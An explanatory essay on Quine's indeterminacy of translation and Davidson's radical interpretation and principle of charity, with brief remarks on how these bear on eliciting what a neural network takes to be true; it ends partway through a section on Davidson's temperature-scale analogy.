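# Indeterminacy of translation and radical interpretation as precedents for eliciting machine knowledge

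## Why did Quine hold that translation has no single right answer?

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine, a logician and philosopher at Harvard, imagined a field linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. The linguist has no interpreter or related language to work from, and can observe only what strikes the speakers' senses and what they then do. From this, the linguist must write a translation manual, which pairs every sentence the speakers could utter with an English one. Quine claimed that different linguists could write manuals that each fit everything any speaker is disposed to say, in any circumstances, yet conflict with one another in countless places. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

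Quine considered the restriction to behaviour natural, because children learn to talk under the same restriction. Parents and neighbours can correct only what they hear and see. He also thought that looking inside speakers' heads would reveal wiring that differs even between people who speak exactly alike. The case may be different for a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, because anyone with access to one can inspect its internals. Some AI safety researchers want to train a system that reads those internals and states in ordinary sentences what the network takes to be true, which again raises the question of whether there is one correct translation.

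### From a rabbit to a dictionary

A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. Waiting for further remarks is a poor way to test the guess. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences that amount to "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker volunteers only one at a time, so a linguist who only listened would never learn that someone who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in different situations and note each time whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither.

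For that the linguist must know what agreement sounds like. Gestures are no guide, since a nod does not mean the same everywhere. Quine's linguist keeps hearing two responses, "Evet" and "Yok", and suspects that they are yes and no in some order. One test is to repeat the speakers' own statements back to them. People mostly agree with what they have just said, so if "Evet" comes back, "Evet" is probably yes. Another is to answer the speakers' remarks with one word or the other and watch which leaves them calmer. (Both tests assume that people are mostly consistent, an assumption that Quine's student Donald Davidson later put at the centre of interpretation.)

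Quine (1968), in *Replies to Smart* and the answers to other critics printed with it, granted that the linguist's choice of signs for assent and dissent is a hypothesis like all the later ones, and differs only in coming first. After a negative question, French speakers switch from *oui* to *si*, and the Japanese *hai* corresponds to an English "no". George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, finds a worse difficulty. Assent must be publicly observable to serve as Quine's evidence, but Quine at one point identified it with the activation of muscle fibres, which people can hardly ever observe. If George is right, the evidence was less clearly defined than Quine supposed, even before the linguist considered whether a word refers to rabbits.

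Quine used assent and dissent to define what he called stimulus meaning. A stimulation, for him, is a pattern of light on the eye over a short stretch of time, together with its counterparts for the other senses. He chose stimulations over rabbits because a good enough fake rabbit prompts the same answer as a real one. Now take a sentence S and a particular speaker at a particular time. A stimulation belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of S if there is some other stimulation such that:

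1. given that other stimulation and then asked S, the speaker would dissent;
2. given the stimulation in question and then asked S again, the speaker would assent.

The negative stimulus meaning is defined like the affirmative one, with "assent" and "dissent" swapped, and the stimulus meaning of S is the pair of the two. The double query isolates what prompts the answer. If someone is away all day tracking a giraffe, the speaker will assent to a sentence reporting this whatever is in view, so the view isn't what prompts the assent. With "Gavagai", the answer changes from dissent to assent when the rabbit appears.

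Stimulus meaning is not quite the same as meaning. Quine imagined a local fly that hovers around rabbits. The speakers know about the fly but the linguist does not, so when they glimpse it near some moving grass, they say "yes" to "Gavagai" where the linguist would not have said "Rabbit". Quine thought that when the whole community shares this knowledge, no experiment could show whether it is part of what "Gavagai" means or just something these people know about rabbits. The linguist can still look for sentences whose stimulus meaning varies little from speaker to speaker, which Quine called observation sentences. "Red" is a very good case and "Rabbit" a fairly good one. "Bachelor" is a very poor one, since whether a face prompts agreement depends on whom the speaker knows.

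In this way the linguist can translate observation sentences, with only the ordinary risk of generalising wrongly. The linguist can also translate some logical words. If an expression reliably turns sentences that people accept into sentences that they reject, and vice versa, it expresses negation. A connective that yields an acceptable compound exactly when both parts are acceptable means "and". The linguist can also identify sentences that speakers affirm whatever the stimulation, and can tell whether two sentences have the same stimulus meaning for one speaker without being able to translate either. By learning the language as a child would, the linguist can also translate "Bachelor" and similar sentences.

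All of this covers only a small part of the language and leaves out sentences about the distant past, the gods or the causes of disease. The linguist translates those by cutting the recorded utterances into recurring pieces, treating the pieces as words, and equating them with English words and constructions so that the sentences already translated come out right. Quine called these equations analytical hypotheses. They generate a translation for every further sentence, but most of those translations cannot be checked independently. The finished manual may work smoothly for years, but Quine did not count this in its favor, because nothing could count as a mistake in translating the unchecked sentences.

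### What "gavagai" refers to

"Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning as "Rabbit". The evidence so far shows that people use the whole sentence when a rabbit is present, but it doesn't establish that the word "gavagai" refers to rabbits. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are a brief temporal stage of a rabbit and undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still attached to the rabbit. "Rabbit", "Rabbit stage" and "Undetached rabbit part" therefore all have the same stimulus meaning when used as whole sentences.

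Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of a rabbit and a part of one. Suppose the linguist points to the ear, then to the foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one, and the speaker says "Evet". Since an ear is not a foot, this would show that "gavagai" means the whole animal, but only if some expression in the question means "is the same as". A second linguist could translate that expression as "belongs to the same animal as". The question was then whether this rabbit part belongs to the same animal as that one, and "Evet" is again the correct answer. If the first linguist tries counting, and hears the word for "one" where a single rabbit sits, the second can take the number words to count the animals to which the parts belong. Each linguist can keep a different translation of "gavagai" by changing how other words are translated.

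Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, complained that readers had made too much of this example. It illustrates what he called the inscrutability of terms, meaning that nothing settles which objects a word stands for. It does not by itself show that any whole sentence has two conflicting translations. His real-life example was Japanese, which uses a small word called a classifier in counting. In a phrase for five oxen, one can attach the classifier to the number, which gives a special numeral for counting animals, followed by a noun for an individual ox. Or one can attach it to the noun, which then works like "cattle", so that the phrase amounts to "five head of cattle". The noun refers to different things under the two analyses, but the whole phrase means five oxen under both.

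### Permuting the objects

The rabbit-stage translation works only if the translator carefully adjusts how expressions for identity and number are translated. Quine came to rely on a more general construction that needs no such adjustments. It uses a proxy function, a rule that assigns each object another object to stand in for it, with no two objects sharing a stand-in.

Suppose a world contains three objects: a rabbit named Bun, a stone named Rock and a tree named Oak. The rabbit sits on the stone. The stone and the tree are heavy, and the rabbit is not. Let the stone stand in for the rabbit, the tree for the stone, and the rabbit for the tree. We can then reinterpret every name to refer to the stand-in of its old bearer, and every predicate to apply to the stand-ins of the things it used to apply to.

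| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Bun" | the rabbit | the stone |
| "Rock" | the stone | the tree |
| "Oak" | the tree | the rabbit |
| "is a rabbit" | the rabbit | the stone |
| "is heavy" | the stone, the tree | the tree, the rabbit |
| "sits on" | the rabbit to the stone | the stone to the tree |

"Bun is a rabbit" is still true, because "Bun" now refers to the stone and "is a rabbit" now applies to the stone. "Bun is heavy" is still false, because the stone is not on the new list for "is heavy". "Bun sits on Rock" is now about the stone and the tree, and it is still true because "sits on" now applies to that pair. "Every rabbit sits on something heavy" is also still true, because the stone is the only thing that now counts as a rabbit, it bears the new "sits on" relation to the tree, and the tree is on the new list for "is heavy".

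The proof for all sentences goes by their construction. Write f for the proxy function.

- **Simple sentences.** "Bun sits on Rock" is true under the ordinary interpretation if the pair (rabbit, stone) belongs to "sits on". Under the new one it is true if the pair (f(rabbit), f(stone)) belongs to the new "sits on". By construction the second condition holds exactly when the first does.
- **Identity.** Since f never gives two objects the same stand-in, f(x) and f(y) are the same object only if x and y are. So "Bun is Rock" stays false, and counting comes out right as well.
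- **"Not", "and", "or".** The truth value of a compound depends only on the truth values of its parts, which have not changed.
- **"Every" and "some".** An object x satisfied the old condition exactly when f(x) satisfies the new one. As x runs through all the objects, f(x) runs through all the stand-ins, so whatever held of every object, or of some object, still does.

Three objects allow six such interpretations, counting the ordinary one, and a world of *n* objects allows *n* factorial. The stand-ins need not be among the original objects. The lecture notes *Ontological relativity II* (2019) give an example in which each thing's stand-in is the whole world minus that thing. "Harry" then refers to the world minus Harry, and "is tall" applies to anything that is the world minus one tall person, so "Harry is tall" remains true.

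Behavioural evidence shows only when speakers accept whole sentences, so it cannot distinguish between rival interpretations of the words in them. Speakers assent to "Gavagai" when they see a rabbit, and they would assent in the same situations if the word referred to everything except the rabbit and the meanings of the other words were adjusted to compensate.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that the trick can preserve a sentence's truth value in every possible situation, not only the actual one. His example was "A cat is on a mat", with "cat" and "mat" reinterpreted by cases. Where some cat is on some mat and some cherry is on some tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees, so the sentence is true because a cherry is on a tree. Where some cat is on some mat but no cherry is on any tree, both words keep their ordinary meanings,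 so the sentence is true for the ordinary reason. In all other situations, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks. No cat is on a mat in these situations, so the original sentence is false, and the reinterpreted one is false too because no cherry is on a quark. The sentence is therefore true in exactly the same situations as before, yet in our world, where there are cherries on trees, "cat" refers to cherries. Putnam proved the general result by choosing a permutation separately for each possible world.

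A natural objection is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause people to say "cat". Putnam answered that this adds one more sentence to our theory, and that a suitable reinterpretation of "cause" will make that sentence true as well. Many philosophers find this answer inadequate, because the objection was that causation itself fixes reference, not that a sentence about causation must be true. David Lewis gave a similar reply to Putnam, that some candidates are more natural than others and so more eligible as referents.

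Even in its strongest form, though, the permutation argument leaves the truth value of every sentence unchanged, so it isn't a problem for anyone who cares only whether a sentence is true.

### The argument from physics

Quine thought the real ground for his doctrine lay elsewhere, and he set it out in his 1970 paper. The argument begins with physics. He considered every sentence that could report an observable event, combined with every possible date and place, whether or not an observer was there. Quine held that even all the true sentences among these, past and future, underdetermine physical theory, meaning that two theories, A and B, could contradict each other and still both agree with every one of those truths.

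A linguist translating a foreign physicist's work starts with the observation sentences, matching them by stimulus meaning. To translate the theoretical sentences, the linguist needs analytical hypotheses, which are supported only by the observation sentences coming out right. Since A and B imply the same observation sentences, a manual under which the physicist believes A and one under which the physicist believes B can both pass this test.

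Quine admitted that simplicity might break the tie, if one manual needed far more roundabout paraphrase than the other. If both manuals are hopelessly clumsy, the linguist may decide that the foreigner holds some third theory, or no coherent theory. Quine wanted the case in which A and B each need about the same moderate amount of paraphrase, at different points. New experiments will not help the linguist choose then, because A and B agree about all of them. Questioning the foreigner will not help either, because the answers are in the foreigner's language and each manual translates them differently. The linguist therefore ends up with whichever manual came to mind first.

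Quine gave no worked example of A and B, but Newtonian mechanics supplies one. Newton believed in absolute space. Suppose A includes the claim that the solar system's centre of mass is at absolute rest, and B includes the claim that it drifts through absolute space at a steady ten kilometres per second. No observation could distinguish A from B, because we only ever measure motion relative to other bodies. One manual might translate the foreign physicist's key sentence as "The centre is at rest", and another as "The centre drifts at ten kilometres per second", with every other absolute velocity adjusted to match. A linguist who accepts A will think the sentence is true if the first manual is right and false if the second is. Simplicity would probably favour one manual here, and many physicists would deny that A and B differ about anything real. Still, the example shows how this argument goes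 further than the permutations, since rival manuals can now assign opposite truth values to the same foreign sentence.

Quine also gave a mathematical example, which he owed to the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Set theorists can treat numbers as sets in more than one way. John von Neumann identified each number with the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is a member of 5. Ernst Zermelo identified each number with the set whose only member is the number before it, so 5 has the single member 4, and 3 is not a member of 5. The sentence "3 is a member of 5" therefore translates into a truth of set theory under von Neumann's scheme and a falsehood under Zermelo's. Quine and Harman both saw the example's weakness, that the sentence made no sense until somebody chose a scheme.

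How much indeterminacy of translation follows depends on how much of physics one thinks observation leaves open. Someone who thinks it leaves open only the most speculative parts need accept indeterminacy only in translating those parts. Quine believed it leaves open even ordinary talk about ordinary bodies. He later retreated somewhat from the premise that observation leaves physics open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* reports that he almost gave up the claim that empirically equivalent theories can contradict each other, and came to count them as rivals when neither can be reduced to the other term by term. This makes it harder to produce a clash in truth value.

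Nobody has produced two complete rival translation manuals for a real language. Quine explained that producing a second would mean repeating all the work of translation while deliberately forgetting the first. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much indeterminacy there is. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, found no good arguments on either side and concluded that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and that the degree is probably not very high.

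### What would all the physical facts settle?

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought Quine's argument showed very little, because any set of data fits more than one theory. Nobody concludes from this that there is no truth about electrons, so he saw no reason to conclude that there is no truth about what a speaker means. On his view, a linguist with two translation manuals is in the same position as a scientist with two hypotheses.

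Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the point, because the parallel with physics holds only up to a stage. We have no standpoint above physics from which to judge it, so we adopt the best physics we have and count its claims as true, knowing that the evidence would have allowed another. Quine claimed that even if we had done this and also knew every truth about nature, past and future, observable or not, including the location of every particle and every speaker's every disposition to speak, the two manuals would both still fit. In his words, indeterminacy withstands "the whole truth about nature". Choosing between A and B as our own physics is a choice about what the world is like. Once we have made it, we still have to choose between A and B as the foreigner's physics, and no fact about the world is left to decide that.

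Quine denied that facts about the brain could settle which translation is right. He was willing to expect a distinctive physical mechanism behind every genuinely distinct mental state. But he would not assume that every distinction people can draw in the vocabulary of belief and meaning marks a distinct state, and he doubted that the question of whether the foreigner really believes A or really believes B had any significance. He argued similarly about bilinguals. A bilingual's nervous system no doubt contains some scheme for matching sentences across the two languages, but another bilingual could have a different scheme and still speak each language in exactly the same way. Examining a person's neurons would show which translation manual they use, but that would not make it the right one.

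This reply is less secure than Quine's tone suggests. Martin and Smith (1974), in *On the Nature and Relevance of Indeterminacy*, pull apart three claims that he tended to run together:

- the evidence supports more than one manual equally well;
- sentences count as translations of each other only relative to a manual;
- there are no facts about translation at all.

The fact that several translation manuals fit the evidence does not establish that there is no fact about which is right. Martin and Smith find that the evidence leaves translation no more indeterminate than physics. They argue that Quine could justify treating the two differently only if meanings explain nothing, whereas electrons explain a great deal. Robert Kirk also questions the step from multiple manuals to the absence of facts, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary. Either Quine already assumes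 that there are no facts about translation beyond the matching of observation sentences, and indeterminacy follows without the argument from physics, or he does not assume this, and the argument from physics does not establish indeterminacy.

George seems to supply the missing premise. For Quine, to say that "gavagai" refers to rabbits is to propose pairing it with our word "rabbit", as part of a manual that accommodates everything people observably say and do. The claim has no further content, so if several pairings fit, no hidden fact makes one of them the right one. This differs from the common picture of reference as a relation out in the world, like fatherhood, where two equally good hypotheses would show only that we cannot tell who the father is. George thinks that Quine's view of what translation claims amount to matters more than the indeterminacy he drew from it, and that Quine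 assumed this view more than he defended it. Chomsky's objection therefore succeeds against readers who think that meaning is a real psychological state awaiting discovery, but not against those who share Quine's starting point. The argument from physics cannot by itself move anyone from one position to the other.

Quine concluded in *Word and Object* that the indeterminacy of translation extends to reports of what other people say or believe. But he described rival translators as agreeing in all their speech except when they translate. Kirk observed that they would also disagree in plain English, as soon as one of them said "The speaker thinks that the centre is at rest". Quine granted that the exception had to cover such reports as well, and agreed with Harman that they too depend on the choice of a translation manual. None of the three had machines in mind, but a system that tells people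 what a neural network takes to be true would be making the same kind of claim, so it is fair to infer that the doctrine, if sound, would apply there too.

### Evans on white rabbits, Searle on his own mind

In 1975 the Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans argued against translating "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" by looking at how words combine. Suppose the speakers have a word for white things, and they say no when a linguist shows them a brown rabbit with a white tail and asks whether it is a white gavagai. If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, they ought to say yes, because a white rabbit part is in plain view. The linguist could save the parts translation by taking the colour word to mean "part of a white animal". But the speakers also use that word of huts and stones, so it would have to mean "part of a white whole", and each further adjective would need similar treatment. The hypothesis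 that "gavagai" refers to rabbits predicts the speakers' answers without these adjustments. Evans held that an account of reference should explain why people who know the parts of a phrase use the whole phrase as they do, and that the rabbit hypothesis explains this better.

Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard, whose replies the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions briefly, hold that Quine can always find another repair. The translations will look odd and complicated, but they ask what rules out that the speakers think that way. The permutation argument gives Quine a stronger answer to Evans. Rabbit parts cause trouble because each rabbit has many of them. Under a proxy function each rabbit has exactly one stand-in, so "white gavagai" applies only to the stand-ins of white rabbits, and every combination works without a special repair. Evans's argument therefore counts against parts,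 and probably against stages, but not against cosmic complements.

Evans's remaining argument appeals to explanation. It is much simpler to say that "gavagai" refers to rabbits than to say that it refers to the universe minus a rabbit. Quine granted that such considerations help a linguist choose a translation, but he called the question of whether they uncover a fact "palpably unreal". Yet in physics, as Martin and Smith document, he treated the simpler of two untested hypotheses as more probable. Evans's defenders can fairly ask why simplicity is evidence of truth about molecules but only a convenience in translation. Quine would have to answer that there is no truth about what words refer to, which is the premise in dispute.

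In 1987 John Searle objected to Quine's argument by appealing to our first-person knowledge of what we mean. When I say "rabbit", he argued, I know that I mean rabbits, and not rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts. If Quine's argument were sound, there would be no difference between meaning one of these and meaning another, even for me. But there obviously is a difference, and we could not understand Quine's examples without grasping it. Searle concluded that the argument must have a false premise, probably the assumption that behaviour contains everything there is to meaning.

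George gives the best reply on Quine's behalf. Quine thought it trivially true that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. Being fluent in a language means finding such statements obvious, without examining evidence about one's own behaviour. The question of which translation manual is right comes up only for someone else's words, or for one's own words seen from within another language. Nobody can stand outside all languages and discover that their own words have no definite reference. So Quine could say without contradiction that his own "rabbit" refers to rabbits, and that a neighbour who talks exactly as he does can be translated in several ways.

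That clears Quine of inconsistency, but it probably would not have satisfied Searle, who was claiming to know a fact about his own mind that holds whatever translation manual anyone uses. But it is hard to see how anyone else could use that knowledge. A speaker whose words had all undergone the permutation, including the word "refers", would also say "My word 'rabbit' refers to rabbits", would also find it too obvious to need evidence, and would also be saying something true. Whatever Searle knows from the inside, the sentence he uses to report it is true under every rival interpretation. Searle was talking about people, but the same would apply to a language model that produced the sentence.

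## How does the principle of charity let an interpreter begin?

Quine's linguist could not even identify yes and no without assuming that people mostly agree with themselves. Donald Davidson thought that interpreters rely on such assumptions throughout. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he asked what knowledge would let an interpreter understand a stranger's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge before the interpreter knew what the stranger meant or believed.

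### One observation, two unknowns

Suppose that Kurt, a stranger, says "Es regnet" and is evidently sincere. An interpreter who knew what the sentence meant could tell what Kurt believes, and one who knew what Kurt believed could make a good guess at what the sentence means. But an interpreter who starts out knowing neither seems to need each to find the other.

Davidson thought the interpreter can detect that Kurt holds the sentence true. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, called this attitude "the vector of two forces", because it results from both what Kurt's words mean and what he believes. An interpreter who knows only that Kurt holds the sentence true can't tell how much each contributed. Anyone who trains a system to report what a neural network takes to be true seems to face the same difficulty, although Davidson was writing about people and applying his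 point to machines is an inference. When such a report is false, the network may be wrong about the world, or the reporting system may have misread a network that is right.

Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, traces Davidson's solution to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who had met a similar problem about choice. People choose between bets partly by how likely they think the outcomes are and partly by how much they want them. Suppose you offer someone who wants a holiday more than a book two bets on a coin. One pays the holiday on heads and the book on tails, and the other pays the reverse. If they don't care which bet they get, they must think heads and tails equally likely, however much more they want the holiday. Once you know that probability, you can use further bets to measure how strongly they want things, and then to find the other probabilities. Davidson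 knew this work well because he had collaborated on decision theory and the theory of measurement at Stanford, as the philosophers Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig recount. He proposed that an interpreter likewise settle belief first, by assuming that the stranger believes roughly what the interpreter would believe in the same situation, and then work out what the stranger's words mean.

### From "Es regnet" to a theory of meaning

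Quine's translation manual pairs sentences with sentences, which falls short of understanding. As the philosopher Piers Rawling points out, you can know that a French sentence translates a German one without understanding either. Davidson wanted a theory that connects each sentence with the circumstances in which it is true.

Davidson took the form of his theory of meaning from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who showed in the 1930s how to define truth for the artificial languages of logic. Tarski required the definition to imply, for each sentence *s* of the language, a theorem of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*", where *p* is a translation of *s*. An English theory of German, for example, should imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that Tarski took translation for granted and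 used it to define truth, whereas Davidson took truth for granted and hoped to use it to explain meaning. Davidson therefore could not require *p* to translate *s*, because the interpreter does not yet know what *s* means. He asked only that the theorems be true and that the whole theory fit the evidence about which sentences people hold true.

Speakers can produce and understand endlessly many sentences, so no interpreter could list a theorem for each. The theorems have to follow from a limited number of axioms about words and ways of combining them. Here are the axioms for a tiny piece of German:

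1. "Schnee" refers to snow.
2. "ist weiss" is true of white things and nothing else.
3. A name followed by a predicate is a true sentence if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to.
4. "Es regnet" is true, when a person says it at a certain time, if and only if it is raining near that person at that time.
5. Two sentences joined by "und" form a true sentence if and only if both are true.

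The first three axioms imply the theorem about snow. All five together imply that "Es regnet und Schnee ist weiss", said by Kurt at noon, is true if and only if it is raining near Kurt at noon and snow is white. Since "und" can join sentences that already contain "und", the five axioms yield infinitely many theorems.

The interpreter has to get the axiom about "Es regnet" from observation, and Davidson's 1973 paper sets out the steps:

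1. Kurt holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, and it is raining near Kurt on Saturday at noon.
2. Anyone who speaks Kurt's language holds "Es regnet" true at a given time if and only if it is raining near them at that time.
3. "Es regnet" is true, when a speaker of Kurt's language says it at a given time, if and only if it is raining near the speaker at that time.

The interpreter reaches the second claim from many observations like the first, on wet days and dry ones, and can tolerate a few exceptions, since Kurt might mistake a garden sprinkler for rain. The third claim replaces "holds true" with "is true", and no number of further observations of Kurt would justify that change. To make it, the interpreter has to assume that people who speak Kurt's language are generally right about whether it is raining.

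A theorem can be true without giving the meaning of the sentence it describes. Because snow is white and grass is green, it is true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson replied that a theory with this theorem would give wrong results for other sentences. To derive it, the interpreter would need axioms that connect "Schnee" with grass, and those axioms would also imply that "Das ist Schnee" is true when someone points at a lawn. German speakers don't hold it true then. The theorems should also hold as laws, which cover situations that never arise. If snow were not white but grass were still green, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false, but the theorem about grass would count it as true. These replies eliminate isolated mismatches but not the permutations described earlier, which leave every sentence true in exactly the same situations.

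### Coherence and correspondence

The assumption that Kurt is right about the rain is part of what Davidson, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Neil Wilson, called the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the principle into coherence and correspondence. Coherence means interpreting the speaker as mostly consistent, someone who accepts what follows from their existing beliefs, while correspondence means interpreting them as mostly right, especially about things in plain view.

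Davidson's example involves two friends watching boats. A ketch and a yawl both have two masts, but the smaller, rear mast stands ahead of the rudder on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. A ketch sails past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If your friend has good eyes and a clear view, Davidson thought it more plausible that they use the word "yawl" differently from you than that they have misjudged the position of the mast. We make such adjustments all the time without noticing, and he held that interpreting a complete stranger works on the same principles.

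Davidson's example mainly illustrates correspondence, but a small addition brings in coherence. Suppose that later, indoors, your friend says that there are plenty of ketches about, that every ketch has two masts, and that no yawl is a ketch. Three interpretations might occur to you:

| What the friend means | The remark about the boat | The remarks made indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Both words have their usual meanings | False, about a boat in plain view | Consistent |
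| "Yawl" means any sailing boat with two masts, and "ketch" has its usual meaning | True | Inconsistent |
| "Yawl" means ketch, and "ketch" means yawl | True | Consistent |

Correspondence counts against the first interpretation and coherence against the second. If every ketch has two masts and there are ketches, then some two-masted boats are ketches, which you can work out without looking at a boat. Only the third interpretation passes both tests, so you would probably conclude that your friend has learned the two words the wrong way round.

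Davidson's rule was to interpret speakers as being right as far as possible, subject to simplicity and to what we know about how people make mistakes, such as misidentifying a distant boat in fog. He sometimes described this as maximising agreement, which is a little misleading because nobody knows how to count beliefs. Rawling asks whether anyone could say what proportion of them must be true. How much people agree also depends on which beliefs are counted. *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* applies charity to all of a person's commitments, including ones they would never think about, such as that their bed will not turn to oatmeal while they sleep. Two people who disagree about religion, politics and the causes of disease still share an enormous number of these commitments.

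Davidson argued that "charity is forced on us". Until you have worked out what most of someone's sentences mean, you can't accuse them of a mistake, because you don't know what they have claimed. You can say that your friend is wrong about this yawl only because you assume you both agree about boats, masts and water. If your interpretation made a speaker wrong about nearly everything, you would have no reason to think it was correct, or even that the noises were speech.

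### Grandy's principle of humanity

Richard Grandy's *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973) describes a case in which interpreting a speaker as right gives the wrong result. Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man at the party with a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. If we simply wanted Paul's beliefs to be true, we would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. But Paul has no idea that this man is there, so it makes much more sense to say that he has a false belief about the man in front of him because of the martini glass.

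Grandy therefore proposed a principle of humanity, on which we should interpret people so that their beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world much as ours are. We then attribute to them the beliefs a person in their position would have, including any mistaken ones. If Paul had grown up being told that the earth is flat, we should expect him to believe it.

Davidson could accept most of this. He had already allowed for mistakes that the interpreter can explain, and he later wrote that understanding requires "the right sort of agreement", which is less than as much agreement as possible. Grandy's version is still an improvement because it explains which mistakes to expect. It also shows how much the interpreter relies on resembling the speaker. We understand Paul's mistake about the martini glass because we would have made it too. To interpret a creature with different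 senses or a very different education, we would need an independent account of how it makes mistakes.

### McGinn's objection

Colin McGinn went further in *Charity, Interpretation, and Belief* (1977) and denied that interpretation requires us to find people mostly right. Davidson needed to hold belief fixed while working out meaning, and McGinn pointed out that we could do that just as well by assuming the speaker's beliefs are false.

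One reply is that calling a belief false does not identify which belief it is. When it is raining, Kurt can be right by believing that it is raining, but he can be wrong by believing that it is snowing, foggy, or dry. McGinn's policy therefore needs a rule for choosing among the errors. The simplest rule is to give every sentence the opposite of its usual meaning. "Es regnet" then means that it is not raining, and since Kurt says it only in the rain, he is always wrong.

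An interpreter can rule out this interpretation from Kurt's use of "oder" (or), but not from his use of "nicht" (not). "Es regnet nicht" would now mean that it is raining, which is still the opposite of what "Es regnet" would mean. But suppose that on a warm, wet day Kurt accepts "Es regnet", rejects "Es ist kalt" (it is cold), and accepts "Es regnet oder es ist kalt". With the meanings reversed, the longer sentence means that it is neither raining nor cold, so Kurt would believe this while rejecting the claim that it is not cold. Coherence therefore rules out this way of making him wrong about everything, even without correspondence. It does not rule out every interpretation on which he is often wrong, and McGinn needed only some of those to be possible.

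McGinn also argued that contact with a thing, such as seeing it, can make a belief be about that thing even if the belief is badly mistaken. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Davidson had wondered whether ancient people who thought the earth was flat were really thinking about the earth, if they believed almost nothing that we believe about it. McGinn thought they obviously were, because they stood on it and looked at it. Similarly, if some people think the stars are holes in a dark dome with a fire behind it, we have no trouble saying that they are wrong about the stars.

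This seems right, and it shows that people can be wrong about most of what matters in a whole subject. It is less clear that they could be wrong about most things. The people who believe in the dome also believe that the stars shine, that they come out at night, that there are many of them, and that clouds can hide them. If we count those beliefs, these people are mostly right even about the stars. Davidson can therefore keep his general claim, but it becomes less informative, because knowing that someone is mostly right in his sense gives us very little reason to trust their astronomy.

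McGinn also suggested another way to break the circle. We can often tell from where people are and how their senses work what they must be experiencing, and so what they are likely to believe. This works even when they are under an illusion. If Kurt sees a straight stick half under water, we can expect it to look bent to him, and we can expect him to believe it is bent if he knows nothing about refraction. Davidson's defenders can reply that we identify an experience as one of rain, or of a bent stick, by what normally causes it, so we are still assuming that people usually get things right. But using McGinn's method is then much the same as applying Grandy's principle, since both involve working out what someone in that position would believe, whether or not it is true.

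Ellis raises a more basic doubt. Even if Davidson is right that an interpreter must assume that speakers are mostly right, it doesn't follow that they are. Someone looking for lost keys at night may have to assume that the keys are under the street lamp, since they couldn't find them anywhere else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers critics who find Davidson too optimistic about human judgment by saying that charity is part of the method of interpretation and was never meant as an empirical claim. That answer makes Ellis's doubt more pressing, because Davidson did conclude that most of our beliefs are true. To reach that conclusion, he needed the further premise that there is nothing more to what someone believes than what a fully informed interpreter could find out. Ellis finds very little argument for this premise in Davidson's work, and what there is seems to presuppose it.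 Someone who thinks beliefs are states inside the head that exist whether or not anyone could interpret them can accept charity as useful advice and reject Davidson's conclusion.

### Which cause is the belief about?

Under the principle of correspondence, the interpreter takes Kurt's simplest beliefs to be about whatever causes them. But every belief has a long chain of causes. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* follows one such chain from a television set back through a cable box and a television station to events in the Middle East, and from there to the formation of the solar system and the Big Bang. The viewer's belief is about the events in the Middle East, but the principle as stated doesn't explain why it isn't about the cable box.

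Davidson's answer, from the 1980s on, was triangulation. A child learning the word "table" responds in similar ways to different tables, and we notice this because we also find the tables, and the child's responses, similar. We can draw one line from the child towards the table, another from us towards the table, and a third between us and the child. The first two lines meet at the table, and Davidson held that this is why the child's word is about tables and not about something nearer, such as the light reaching the child's eyes, which is different from the light reaching ours.

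Davidson also thought that the triangle explains how anyone gets the idea of being wrong. A creature on its own would just respond to things. When two creatures respond to the same thing and one responds unexpectedly, they have a reason to distinguish how things are from how one of them takes things to be. He held that nobody can have beliefs without grasping this distinction, and concluded that only creatures that communicate can think. This is a very strong claim, and many people will doubt it because animals such as dogs seem to them to think.

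A shared cause is not enough to fix what a belief is about. Two people who watch the same news on separate televisions share both the station and the Big Bang as causes of their beliefs. Comparing many occasions helps rule out such causes. The Big Bang lies behind everything the viewers say, so it can't explain why they talk about a war today and an election tomorrow. The station also stays the same when the subject changes, and viewers of other stations use the same words about the same war. The viewers' words vary with the events reported. This method can only separate causes that vary independently, so it cannot distinguish a rabbit from its undetached parts. Triangulation also requires both parties to group things in similar ways. If a child saw no similarity between one table and the next, we would find no pattern in what the child said.

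### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson agreed with Quine that more than one interpretation would remain possible after all of this. In his example of a permutation, each reference shifts 100 miles south, so "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. But he rejected Quine's conclusion that there are no facts about meaning. He compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, but this does not make temperature unreal or either scale wrong.

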